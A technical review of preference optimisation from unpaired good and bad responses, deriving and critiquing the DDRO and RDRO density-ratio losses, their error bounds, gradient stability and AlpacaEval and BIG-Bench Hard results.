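Dumoulin and colleagues give an example of how badly learning from comparisons can fail in this situation. One person likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee. One of them, chosen at random, compares two cups at random temperatures, and nobody records which person it was. A model that assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them enjoys. Lukewarm coffee does well in the comparisons because each person prefers it to the other's favourite, and both prefer it to anything more extreme.

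They repeated the experiment with language models. Two models, one trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and the other on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, served as the annotators. Longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities, so the choice rule corrected for length. Without this correction, the annotator trained on long sentences would have chosen a short sentence over a long one 97% of the time. The researchers then trained a third model on 32,768 comparisons. When a randomly chosen annotator judged each pair, the third model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator did. When a single annotator that favored both short and long sentences judged all the pairs, the model learned to write both kinds.

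Single marks behave more like the second case. If labeller i supplies a share wᵢ of the marks and approves a fraction tᵢ of the responses, the pooled preferred distribution is a weighted average of the individual ones:

$$p^+=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,t_i\,p_i^+}{\sum_i w_i\,t_i}$$

Suppose a reference model serves iced, lukewarm and hot coffee equally often. Half the drinkers approve iced coffee with probability 0.9, lukewarm with 0.1 and hot with 0, and the other half have the opposite tastes. The pooled p+ is (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), so both favourites remain common. If everyone instead approved lukewarm coffee with probability 0.6, it would become the most common choice, which is reasonable because a random drinker would be more likely to accept it than either alternative.

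This average gives more weight to lenient labellers. If two people mark equally many responses, and one approves 60% while the other approves 20%, the lenient one supplies three times as many good examples and so has three times as much influence on p+.

When people disagree, repeated rounds increasingly favor the majority, even a small one. If 55% of the drinkers like iced coffee and 45% like hot, the first round sets the odds of the model serving iced rather than hot at 11 to 9. Each further round multiplies those odds by 11/9. The model serves iced coffee 88% of the time after ten rounds and 98% after twenty.

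Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, found a rule that prevents this. In each round, the first group's preferences select a fixed share q of the training examples and the second group's preferences select the rest. A group's influence then no longer grows as the model drifts toward its preferences. They prove that the model keeps both groups' favourites, in proportions close to q and 1 − q, provided each group gives the other's favourites low scores and responses outside both sets become less likely in every round. In the coffee example, the proportions would settle at 55% and 45%.

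To apply this rule, a developer has to know which group each mark came from, but the usual format for unpaired data does not record who gave the mark. Dumoulin and colleagues separated their two annotators without that information in the coffee experiment, but the same approach failed with the language models.

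## Direct density ratio optimization (DDRO)

Supervised fine-tuning on the good responses already moves a model toward the preferred distribution, but it does not use the bad responses. Direct density ratio optimization (DDRO), which Higuchi and Suzuki presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, trains a model on both sets at once. The method is based on the older statistical problem of estimating the ratio of two distributions from samples of each.

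### Estimating a ratio from samples

The density ratio in DDRO is g\* = p-/p+, which is 0.25, 2.33 and 19 for responses A, B and C in the running example. Direct methods fit a function g(x,y) with adjustable parameters to this ratio in one step, rather than estimating p- and p+ separately and then dividing. *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, 2012) reports that separate estimation does not perform well in practice. (Taiji Suzuki later developed DDRO with Rei Higuchi.) Separate estimation is hopeless for whole responses from a language model, because almost every response that isn't very short appears only once, in one of the piles, so counting gives a ratio of either zero or infinity.

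Fitting requires a measure of error, and Sugiyama and colleagues use the Bregman divergence. Take a function f whose graph curves upward everywhere, and draw its tangent at the point v. The Bregman divergence is the height of the curve above that tangent at another point u:

$$\mathrm{Breg}_f(u\,\|\,v)=f(u)-f(v)-f'(v)(u-v)$$

It is zero when u = v and positive otherwise. If f(u) = u²/2, it is half the squared difference between u and v. Other choices of f penalise some errors more heavily than others.

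To fit g, we would like to minimise the average of Breg(g\*‖g) over the good responses. That looks impossible, since g\* is the unknown. But expanding the average gives three terms, where E₊ and E₋ stand for averages over the good and the bad responses:

$$E_+[f(g^*)]+E_+[f'(g)\,g-f(g)]-E_+[g^*f'(g)]$$

The first term does not depend on g, so it makes no difference to the fit. The second contains only g. The third still contains g\*, but averaging over the good pile means multiplying by p+, and p+ times g\* is p-. The third term is therefore an average over the bad pile, and the loss becomes

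$$E_+[f'(g)\,g-f(g)]-E_-[f'(g)]$$

The true ratio no longer appears, so a developer can compute both remaining averages from the two sets of samples. The g that minimises their difference is the one closest to g\*. Replacing p+ times g\* with p- assumes that every response in the bad set had some chance of being marked good.

With f(u) = (u − 1)²/2, the loss is ½E₊[g²] − E₋[g] plus a constant. Statisticians call this least-squares importance fitting (LSIF). In *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009) introduced a version with an explicit formula for the solution, so it needs no iterative training. *A Unified Framework for Multi-distribution Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows algebraically that the loss equals half the average squared error of the ratio, minus a constant.

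DDRO uses a different function, f(u) = u log u − (1 + u) log(1 + u). Its derivative is log(u/(1 + u)), and substituting both into the loss gives

$$E_+[\log(1+g)]+E_-[\log(1+1/g)]$$

This is logistic regression, the standard method for sorting examples into two classes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct pile. If someone draws a response from an equal mix of the two piles, the probability that it came from the good pile is p+/(p+ + p-), or 1/(1 + g\*). In the running example, 1/(1 + g\*) is 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05, which equal the approval probabilities because the approval share t is one half. So any classifier that has learned to tell the piles apart has also learned the density ratio. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) traces this connection to work by Qin in 1998.

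Both losses have their minimum at g\*, so the choice between them would not matter with unlimited data and a flexible enough g. It matters a great deal when the fit is imperfect. Suppose the estimated ratio is 27 instead of 19 for C and 0.5 instead of 0.25 for A. The error on C adds 0.64 to the least-squares loss, and the error on A adds 0.025. For the logistic loss, the figures are 0.001 for C and 0.044 for A. Least squares would therefore mainly reduce the error on C, even though C makes up only 2% of the good examples, while logistic regression would mainly reduce the error on A, which is common.

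The Bregman divergence also applies to paired data. Kim, Bae and colleagues used it in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* to build a family of losses that includes direct preference optimization (DPO). *BSO* (2026), which applies density ratios to safety training, identifies DPO as the logistic case.

### Putting the language model inside the ratio

An ordinary ratio estimator would be a separate network, and the developer would still have to turn its output into a language model. Higuchi and Suzuki avoid the extra network. The mixture relation gave g\* = (1/r\* − t)/(1 − t), where r\* = p+/p_ref is the likelihood ratio that a perfectly matched model would have. They replace r\* with the trained model's actual likelihood ratio, ρ = p_θ/p_ref:

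$$g_\theta=\frac{1/\rho-t}{1-t}$$

Before training, ρ and g_θ are both 1 for every response, which would be the right value of g_θ if the two piles were identical. Both change as training changes the model's probabilities. At t = 0.5, raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8 gives ρ = 1.6 and g_θ = 0.25, the correct value. The developer puts g_θ into the logistic loss, averages the loss over the good pile and over the bad pile, and adjusts θ to reduce the sum of the two averages.

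If the divergence reaches zero, g_θ must equal g\* for every response that p+ can produce. Then 1/ρ = 1/r\*, so p_θ = p+ for each of those responses. Their probabilities under p+ sum to one, so the trained model assigns zero probability to all other responses and therefore equals the preferred distribution.

The loss averages over the good and bad examples separately, so the number of each does not affect its target. The developer must still set t to the true approval share, because t appears in the formula that links g_θ to the model.

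The formulas become much simpler at t = ½. There g_θ = 2/ρ − 1, and after dropping constants the loss is

$$-\log\rho\ \text{ on good examples},\qquad -\log(2-\rho)\ \text{ on bad examples}$$

The first part is supervised fine-tuning, because −log ρ differs from −log p_θ only by a term that training cannot change. The second part is supervised fine-tuning of the implied unpreferred distribution on the bad examples. At t = ½, this distribution is p_ref(2 − ρ). Up to constants, the expected loss is therefore the KL divergence from p+ to the trained model plus the KL divergence from p- to the implied unpreferred distribution. Both are zero when p_θ = p+. This version of the proof works even when a program marks each answer right or wrong and g\* is infinite for every wrong answer. The derivation from the Bregman divergence excludes that case.

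### The barrier at twice the original probability

On a bad example, the loss −log(2 − ρ) rises to infinity as ρ approaches 2. This enforces the ceiling from the mixture relation, because ρ = 2 would imply that the response has an unpreferred probability of zero, which contradicts its presence among the bad examples. For other values of t, the loss goes to infinity as ρ approaches 1/t.

Training adjusts log p_θ, and the force that each example exerts on it is the slope of the loss with respect to log ρ. A good example always pushes up with force 1. A bad example pushes down with force

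$$\frac{\rho}{2-\rho}$$

This is 1 at the start of training, 19 when ρ has risen to 1.9, and only 0.05 when ρ has fallen to 0.1. DDRO therefore strongly pushes down the probability of bad responses that have become more probable and has little effect on those that are already rare.

At the preferred distribution, the forces cancel. A makes up 80% of the good pile, which gives an upward push of 0.8. It also makes up 20% of the bad pile, and with ρ = 1.6 each of those examples pushes down with force 4, for a total of 0.8. The upward and downward pushes are both 0.18 for B and both 0.02 for C.

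A cruder loss would use +log ρ in place of −log(2 − ρ) for bad examples. The downward force would then be 1 however rare the response had become. B would be pushed up by 0.18 and down by 0.42, and C up by 0.02 and down by 0.38. Neither pair would ever balance, and the loss would fall without limit as the probabilities of B and C went to zero. Under DDRO, the model can gain at most log 2, or about 0.69, on one bad example.

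Least squares would reintroduce the problem in another form, because its term for a bad example, −g_θ = 1 − 2/ρ, also falls without limit as ρ goes to zero. Good examples with the same response would prevent this in expectation, but a given sample may not contain any.

That last difficulty also affects the logistic version, though less severely. In the running example, every response appears in both piles, so the loss pushes the same probability both up and down. In UF-G, which has one response per prompt, each prompt-response pair appears only once, marked either good or bad. A model that could memorise all the data would lower its loss by giving each good response a probability of 1 and each bad one a probability of 0. The barrier at ρ = 2 applies only to bad examples, so the −log ρ term doesn't stop a good response from passing it. The upward and downward pushes can balance only through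 similar responses to similar prompts, which share the model's parameters. DDRO can therefore recover p+ from such data only to the extent that the model generalises.

### The error bound

Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the trained model approaches p+ as the data grow, and give a rate. Let N be the number of good examples, M the number of bad ones, and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that minimise the loss on the sample. In the form that Takahashi and colleagues restate, the bound is

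$$E\Big[E_+\big[(p_{\hat\theta}-p^+)^2\big]\Big]\le\frac{2(1-t)^2}{t^2m_+^2\,\mu}\Big[\inf_\theta L(\theta)+4C\big(R_N+R_M\big)\Big]$$

The left side is the average squared error in the probabilities of responses drawn from p+. Inside the brackets, inf L is the smallest divergence any parameter setting can achieve, which is zero if some setting reproduces p+. R_N and R_M are Rademacher complexities, which measure how well models of this kind can fit random noise in N or M examples. They usually shrink like 1/√N and 1/√M, so a hundred times as much data reduces them by a factor of ten.

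The remaining quantities are constants, but some are very large. C grows with the largest value of g\*. The constant μ is a lower limit on the curvature of f. For the logistic choice, that curvature is 1/(u(1 + u)), which falls toward zero as the ratio u grows, so μ can be positive only if the ratios have an upper limit. With a limit of 19, as in the running example, μ is 1/380. The constant m₊ is the smallest probability that p+ gives to any response it can produce.

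If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of one half, then m₊ is at most 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and 1/m₊² is more than 10¹²⁰. Even if every other constant were 1, the right side would not fall below 1 until N exceeded 10²⁴⁰. The squared difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the bound gives no information for smaller N.

The factor 1/m₊² turns out to be unnecessary. Subtracting g\* from g_θ and rearranging gives

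$$p^+-p_\theta=(1-t)\;p_\theta\;\frac{p^+}{p_{\text{ref}}}\;(g_\theta-g^*)$$

Here p_θ is at most 1 and p+/p_ref is at most 1/t, so the error in the probability is at most (1 − t)/t times the error in the ratio. Squaring both sides gives the same bound without m₊.

Even without the factor, the bound is not useful for long responses, because the squared error on its left side can be tiny even when the model is bad. Suppose that p+ is uniform over 2²⁰⁰ responses, and that a badly trained model is uniform over 2²⁰⁰ entirely different ones. The model never produces a response that p+ would, yet its squared error is only 4 × 10⁻¹²¹, because both probabilities are tiny for every response. To rule out this model, the bound would have to fall below that number, which again takes more than 10²⁴⁰ examples. A measure of relative error would detect the failure. For example, the KL divergence from p+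 to the model is infinite here.

The theorem shows that the loss has the right target, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a model trained on 15,000 responses. A better proof may not be able to guarantee much more. *Bounds on $L_p$ Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via $f$-Divergence Loss Functions* (Kitazawa, 2025) derives a lower bound on the error for a broad class of ratio estimators. For squared error and higher powers, the bound contains a term that grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the two distributions. That divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. If the divergence between good and bad responses is only 0.05 per token, it totals 10 over 200 tokens, and $e^{10}$ is about 22,000.

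### Gradient spikes and the log-sigmoid wrapper

Higuchi and Suzuki found that training on this loss is unstable in practice. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, spikes.

Response length helps explain why, because the barrier applies to the likelihood ratio of a whole response, which is the product of its tokens' ratios. If training makes each token of a 200-token response just 0.35% more probable, the whole response becomes twice as probable. Fine-tuning on good responses can easily raise the probability of a bad response this much if it shares their vocabulary and format. As ρ approaches 2, the force ρ/(2 − ρ) goes to infinity, so a single bad example can dominate the update for the whole batch.

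Takahashi and colleagues attribute the instability to the fact that g\* can grow without limit. That explanation fits the least-squares loss, which contains g². In the logistic loss at t = ½, the force from a good example is 1 however large g_θ becomes. The force instead becomes very large as ρ nears 2 and g_θ nears zero. Large true ratios can still make the estimate inaccurate, as the error bound indicates, but they do not by themselves produce the spikes.

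Higuchi and Suzuki's remedy is to pass the loss of each example through the function

$$S(u)=\log\sigma(u)=-\log(1+e^{-u})$$

before averaging. S increases with u, so an example with a higher loss before the transformation still has a higher loss after it. But S flattens out for large u and never exceeds zero, so no example can have an infinite loss. At t = ½ the wrapped loss is

$$\log\frac{2}{2+\rho}\ \text{ on good examples},\qquad \log\frac{2}{4-\rho}\ \text{ on bad examples}$$

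The force from a good example is now ρ/(2 + ρ) upward, and the force from a bad one is ρ/(4 − ρ) downward.

| ρ | Good, original | Good, wrapped | Bad, original | Bad, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 0.49 | 19 | 0.90 |
| 1.99 | 1 | 0.50 | 199 | 0.99 |

The wrapper removes the spikes from the right-hand column, but it also weakens the upward push on good responses that have become rare. The original loss pushes these responses up as strongly as any other good response, whereas the wrapped loss gives them almost no push. Once a good response has started to disappear, its remaining good labels therefore do little to bring it back.

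### What the wrapper does to the target

Takahashi and colleagues point out that S changes the objective, so the guarantee of statistical consistency no longer applies to the loss DDRO uses in practice. An increasing function preserves the order of individual examples' losses but not necessarily the order of their averages, which determine the minimum.

The new minimum is easy to find at t = ½. At the lowest point of the expected wrapped loss for one response, the upward and downward forces cancel:

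$$\frac{r^*}{2+\rho}=\frac{2-r^*}{4-\rho}$$

The solution is ρ = 3r\* − 2. Multiplying by p_ref gives

$$p_\theta=p_{\text{ref}}+3\,(p^+-p_{\text{ref}})$$

These probabilities sum to one, so they describe the best model as long as none is negative. The wrapper thus triples the distance the model is supposed to move from the reference model. Suppose a model gives two responses equally often, and the labeller approves one 55% of the time and the other 45%. The preferred distribution is then 55% and 45%, but the wrapped loss leads to 65% and 35%. If the approval probabilities are two thirds and one third, the wrapped loss leads to 100% and 0%.

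In the running example, the formula would give A a probability of 1.4 and the other two responses negative probabilities, so at least one response must have probability zero at the minimum. The minimum is (1, 0, 0), a model that always answers A. Its expected wrapped loss is −1.109, compared with −1.032 for the preferred distribution (0.80, 0.18, 0.02). Moving a little probability from A raises the loss at a rate of 0.25 if it goes to B and 0.625 if it goes to C. Since the loss is convex, this means no other distribution has a lower loss.

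Reward maximisation without a KL penalty would also produce this collapsed model. Its approval rate is 80%, higher than the preferred distribution's 69.5%, so a developer who cares only about approval might be happy with it. But the argument for using DDRO over other methods was that it converges to p+. The wrapped loss converges to a different distribution, so more data would not fix the problem.

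DDRO's full loss includes a KL penalty, β·KL(p_θ‖p_ref), which could in principle hold the model back, but Higuchi and Suzuki leave it out of the gradient calculation, also for stability. The penalty then changes the reported loss but not the updates, so the value of β makes no difference to training. Even an active penalty would not restore the original target. With β = 0.1, the minimum in the running example would be about (0.967, 0.032, 0.001), close to the result of three rounds of exact matching.

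Takahashi and colleagues saw results consistent with this when they trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on UF-G. DDRO's gradients stayed small, which on its own would suggest stable training. But the log-likelihood ratios of both the good and the bad responses moved far from zero, which they interpret as an excessive departure from the reference model. A loss whose minimum lies three times too far away, with no working penalty on distance, would tend to produce that pattern. The curves alone cannot prove the connection, since the correct p+ for this dataset is unknown.

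### Experiments

Higuchi and Suzuki tested DDRO on Meta's LLaMA 7B and on open Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared it with KTO and BCO (binary classifier optimization), two other methods for unpaired data, and with DPO. They conclude that DDRO performs better than existing methods.

One of Higuchi and Suzuki's benchmarks was AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the trained model's responses with an opponent's and the score is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins. They do not name the opponent, which makes the scores harder to interpret. They also give no scores for the models before training, so a reader cannot tell whether a method improved a model or only damaged it less than the other methods did. The data also fall outside the theory. The Pythia and LLaMA reference models had not written the training responses, so there was no reason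 to expect the mixture relation, on which g_θ depends, to hold.

Takahashi and colleagues later tested DDRO again while developing their own method, which uses the relative density ratio. They used newer models that already followed instructions, in four sizes from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and repeated each run with three random seeds. In AlpacaEval, they compared the models' responses with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrected the scores for the judge's bias toward long responses. The table gives the percentage of wins. They trained DPO on the pairs from which MIX-14K was made.

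| Model | KTO, UF-G | DDRO, UF-G | KTO, MIX-14K | DDRO, MIX-14K | DPO, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3 3B | 9.9 | 12.1 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.3 | 15.7 | 13.9 | 17.3 | 16.0 |

KTO and DDRO perform almost equally on the Qwen models, and DPO beats both. On the larger Llama model, DDRO does much better than KTO with either dataset, but on the smaller one it does better only with UF-G.

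The same researchers also tested the models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, after each kind of training. These scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | KTO, UF-G | DDRO, UF-G | KTO, MIX-14K | DDRO, MIX-14K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.2 | 27.9 | 24.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 3B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 61.5 | 66.8 | 69.9 |

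The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores are useless for comparing methods because the model already scored close to zero before preference training. With KTO, the larger Llama model scored only 19.0% on UF-G, compared with 66.8% on MIX-14K, and the smaller Llama model scored more than twice as high on UF-G. KTO training seems to have gone badly wrong in that setting, which would also explain much of DDRO's lead there on AlpacaEval. DDRO's lead on MIX-14K, 17.3% to 13.9%, is better evidence in its favour. DDRO also did worse on UF-G, where the larger Llama model scored 61.5% on the reasoning tasks, about eight points less than with MIX-14K.

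Takahashi and colleagues trained every method with the same learning rate for one pass through the data. UF-G has 15,732 responses, so at 128 per batch one pass is only about 123 updates. After so few updates, a model is still far from the minimum of any of these losses, which may be why the models trained with DDRO's wrapped loss did not visibly collapse to a single answer. With so little training, the scores compare the directions in which the methods start to move a model, and are only weak evidence about the distributions to which the methods would eventually converge.

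## Relative density ratio optimization (RDRO)

The log-sigmoid wrapper stops DDRO's gradient spikes, but it also moves the minimum of the loss away from the preferred distribution. In April 2026, Takahashi and colleagues proposed relative density ratio optimization (RDRO), which is meant to train stably while keeping the preferred distribution as its target. RDRO replaces DDRO's density ratio g\*, which is infinite wherever the good and bad responses do not overlap, with the relative density ratio r\*, which never exceeds 1/t.

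Statisticians had already replaced the ordinary density ratio with the relative one in other settings. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* tested the relative ratio on artificial datasets with 300 samples from each of two distributions. In two of them, the ordinary ratio went to infinity, while the relative ratio with a mixing weight of one half stayed below 2. Higher weights made the true ratio smoother and generally easier to estimate. *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2012) used the relative ratio to detect when a time series starts to behave differently.

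For a language model, the new ratio also simplifies the formulas. DDRO computes g_θ = (1/ρ − t)/(1 − t), which is negative when the likelihood ratio ρ exceeds 1/t, making DDRO's loss on a bad example undefined. RDRO estimates r\* as ρ itself, which is positive for any response the trained model can produce. If ρ equals r\* for every response, the trained model matches the preferred distribution.

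### Deriving the loss

RDRO measures the error in ρ with a Bregman divergence, as DDRO does for g_θ, but averages it over the reference model's responses instead of the good ones. Written out, the average is

$$E_{\text{ref}}[f(r^*)]+E_{\text{ref}}[f'(\rho)\,\rho-f(\rho)]-E_{\text{ref}}[r^*f'(\rho)]$$

Training cannot change the first term. The last one contains the unknown r\*, but p_ref times r\* is p+, so it equals the average of f'(ρ) over the good responses. With the same logistic f as in DDRO, the loss becomes

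$$E_{\text{ref}}[\log(1+\rho)]+E_+[\log(1+\rho)-\log\rho]$$

This is the loss of a classifier that tries to tell the good responses from the reference model's output as a whole. The dataset has no separate sample of that output, but the mixture relation supplies one: an average over the reference model's responses is t times the average over the good pile plus 1 − t times the average over the bad pile. Let T = log ρ and softplus(T) = log(1 + e^T). Collecting the terms gives

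$$(1+t)\,\text{softplus}(T)-T\ \text{ on good examples},\qquad (1-t)\,\text{softplus}(T)\ \text{ on bad examples}$$

A good example therefore counts both as a good response and, with weight t, as part of the reference model's output, while a bad example counts only as part of that output. So a developer who can draw fresh responses from the reference model could use the previous formula without a value for t or any responses marked as bad. Takahashi and colleagues say that having to mark every example as good or bad is a limitation, and suggest removing it by borrowing from research on positive and unlabelled data.

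We can check that the minimum is in the right place using response B from the running example, which makes up 18% of the good pile and 42% of the bad pile. With t = 0.5, its r\* is 0.6. The slope of softplus(T) is ρ/(1 + ρ), which is 0.375 at ρ = 0.6. Each good B therefore pushes log ρ up with force 1 − 1.5 × 0.375 = 0.4375, and each bad B pushes it down with force 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.1875. Weighted by B's share of each pile, the upward force is 0.18 × 0.4375 = 0.07875 and the downward force is 0.42 × 0.1875 = 0.07875. These cancel, so ρ stays at 0.6.

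The same holds for any response. Its total contribution to the loss is (p+ + p_ref) log(1 + ρ) − p+ log ρ, which is minimized only at ρ = p+/p_ref. The resulting probabilities add up to one, so the model can reach the minimum for every response at once. This is impossible with DDRO's wrapped loss, because its formula would give A a probability of 1.4.

The derivation averages the two piles separately, but the PyTorch function that Takahashi and colleagues print returns all the losses in one list. It would be easy to take a plain average over that list by mistake, which would weight each pile by its size. This is harmless for MIX-14K, whose piles are equal in size. For UF-G, with 39% good examples and t = 0.39, a response equally common in both piles should stay at ρ = 1, but the plain average would make its contribution to the loss lowest at ρ ≈ 0.74.

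### Where the pushes stop

For any ρ, the upward force from a good example and the downward force from a bad one are

$$\frac{1-t\rho}{1+\rho}\ \text{ (good, upward)},\qquad \frac{(1-t)\rho}{1+\rho}\ \text{ (bad, downward)}$$

The first lies between −t and 1, and the second between 0 and 1 − t, so no single example can produce the huge forces that the original DDRO loss allows. The table compares RDRO with wrapped DDRO at t = ½.

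| ρ | Good, RDRO | Good, wrapped DDRO | Bad, RDRO | Bad, wrapped DDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1.9 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 3 | −0.13 | 0.60 | 0.38 | undefined |

Wrapped DDRO most strongly raises the probability of good responses that have already become more probable, and barely raises that of good responses that have become rare. RDRO acts most strongly on the rare ones, stops raising a good response's probability at ρ = 1/t, and lowers it above that point.

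This stopping point matters for data such as UF-G, where each response appears only once. A model that memorised the data under the original DDRO loss would keep raising the probability of each good response toward 1. Under RDRO it would stop at ρ = 1/t, which is the correct value for a response that the labeller approves every time. Memorisation would still be a mistake, since one good mark does not show that approval is certain, but RDRO would limit the resulting error.

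Earlier work on relative ratios used least squares instead of logistic regression. Takahashi and colleagues chose the logistic version because it performed better, and the forces may explain why. With least squares, a good example pushes up with force ρ(1 − tρ), which is only 0.095 at ρ = 0.1 and t = ½, so a good response that had become rare would be pushed up only weakly. A bad example pushes down with force (1 − t)ρ², which has no upper limit.

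The approval share t also works as a regulariser, keeping the trained model near the reference model, because good examples stop raising a response's probability once it reaches 1/t times its probability under the reference model. This limit applies to the whole response, whatever its length, so KL(p+‖p_ref) is at most log(1/t), or 0.94 at t = 0.39. Over 200 tokens, that averages less than 0.005 per token. RDRO's loss has no separate KL penalty and does not need one if t is right. A developer can raise t to hold the model closer to the reference model, but the loss then no longer trains the model toward p+.

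### The error bound without the smallest probability

Takahashi and colleagues prove a bound on the same squared error as Higuchi and Suzuki:

$$E\Big[E_+\big[(p_{\hat\theta}-p^+)^2\big]\Big]\le\frac{2}{t\mu}\Big[\inf_\theta L(\theta)+4C\big(t\,R_N+(1-t)R_M\big)\Big]$$

The symbols have the same roles as in DDRO's bound, but m₊, the smallest probability that p+ gives to any response it can produce, does not appear. This is because p_θ − p+ equals p_ref(ρ − r\*) and p_ref is at most 1, so the error in probability is never larger than the error in the ratio. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that their guarantee is much tighter than DDRO's.

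Much of that advantage comes from the factor 1/m₊² in Higuchi and Suzuki's proof, where it was unnecessary too. Without it, the factor in front of DDRO's bound is 2(1 − t)²/(t²μ), which is half of RDRO's when t = ½ and μ is the same for both.

The main improvement is in μ and C, which depend on how large the ratios can get. In the running example, g\* reaches 19, so μ is at most 1/380. If the ratios never exceed 2, μ can be 1/6. This requires both r\* and the trained model's ρ to stay below 2, and RDRO's loss encourages but does not enforce this limit on ρ.

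The bound still says little about long responses. It measures squared errors in probabilities that are all tiny, so it cannot rule out the model from the previous section that spreads its probability over 2²⁰⁰ entirely wrong responses. An intermediate step in the proof is more informative:

$$E_{\text{ref}}\big[(\rho-r^*)^2\big]\le\frac{2}{\mu}L(\theta)$$

If the reference model divides its responses evenly between the right set and the wrong set, the left side of the inequality is 4 for the bad model, although the model's squared error in probability is only 4 × 10⁻¹²¹. The inequality also limits the overall difference between the trained model and p+. If L were 0.001 and μ were 1/6, the probabilities they assign to any set of responses could differ by at most about 0.055. The final theorem loses this information by converting the ratios back into probabilities.

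Even this inequality helps only if L is small, which the theorem does not show for long responses. R_N and R_M measure how well the probabilities p_θ can fit noise, but the loss depends on ρ, which is p_θ divided by p_ref. When p_ref is 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, a change of that size in p_θ changes ρ by 1. The proof switches from ratios to probabilities without the factor 1/p_ref that this change of scale appears to require. If C has to include that factor, there is again a tiny probability in the denominator.

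### Results on AlpacaEval

Takahashi and colleagues tested RDRO against DDRO and KTO, using the same four models, two datasets and three random seeds for each method. The table shows RDRO's win rate on AlpacaEval and its lead over each of the other two methods in percentage points.

| Model | RDRO, UF-G | Lead over DDRO | Lead over KTO | RDRO, MIX-14K | Lead over DDRO | Lead over KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
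| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 12.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 12.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.3 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 17.1 | −0.2 | 3.2 |

On UF-G, RDRO had the highest average for every model, and its advantage over the other two methods was statistically significant for the two Llama models. On MIX-14K, the three methods scored similarly, except that KTO scored lower with the larger Llama model.

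### How far the models moved

The difference between RDRO and DDRO is clearer on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. After training on UF-G, the larger Llama model answered 70.1% correctly with RDRO and 61.5% with DDRO. RDRO scored a similar 69.4% after training on MIX-14K. The responses in UF-G were selected for helpfulness, so there is little reason to expect them to teach reasoning. The test therefore mainly shows how much ability each method preserves, and RDRO seems to have avoided damage that DDRO caused.

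The training curves for the larger Llama model on UF-G fit this explanation. RDRO's gradients were larger than those of wrapped DDRO or KTO but did not explode. Its log-likelihood ratios for both good and bad responses stayed closer to zero than DDRO's, while the gap between good and bad kept growing. Takahashi and colleagues argue that a stable method should avoid both exploding gradients and large departures from the reference model, and that small gradients are the wrong test of stability. This definition favors their own method, but the reasoning scores give some independent support for staying close to the reference model.

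The comparison cannot separate the effect of the new ratio from that of removing the wrapper. Takahashi and colleagues also clipped gradients to a maximum norm of 1. Running the original, wrapper-free DDRO loss with the same clipping would show whether DDRO needed a different ratio or only a cruder way to limit the spikes.

They also varied t for all four models. On UF-G, the AlpacaEval scores changed only slightly, which they interpret as robustness to t. They recommend setting t to the fraction of good examples. On MIX-14K, RDRO and DDRO did not differ significantly at most values of t.

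I would expect scores to be insensitive to t early in training even if t mattered a great deal later.

At the start of training, ρ is 1 and the forces from good and bad examples are both (1 − t)/2, so changing t only rescales the gradient. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most of that rescaling. The value of t affects the direction of training only once the likelihood ratios have moved away from 1, and a run on UF-G lasts only about 123 updates. The flat curves are therefore weak evidence that a developer doesn't need an accurate t.

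### Was KTO well tuned?

The larger Llama model trained with KTO on UF-G scored 19.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, which is so low that it casts doubt on the whole comparison with KTO on UF-G.

One possible cause is the imbalance between good and bad examples. Takahashi and colleagues used KTO code from Hugging Face, which advises giving the rarer label extra weight so that the ratio of total good weight to total bad weight is between 1:1 and 4:3. In UF-G the unweighted ratio is about 0.63:1, so each good example would need a weight of roughly 1.6 to 2.1. The default is 1, and Takahashi and colleagues mention no adjustment in their training details. MIX-14K is balanced without weights, and KTO did much better there.

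The learning rate is a less likely cause. Takahashi and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for every method, the bottom of the range that Hugging Face recommends for KTO. A low rate can leave a model undertrained, but it would not normally destroy its ability to reason.

Higuchi and Suzuki used a rate ten times higher for KTO on the same dataset and saw no such failure. On all four of their models, KTO's BIG-Bench Hard score was within about 1.2 points of DDRO's, and its AlpacaEval score was 14 to 15 points higher. However, their Pythia and LLaMA models scored only 26% to 33% on the reasoning tasks, so they had less reasoning ability to lose.

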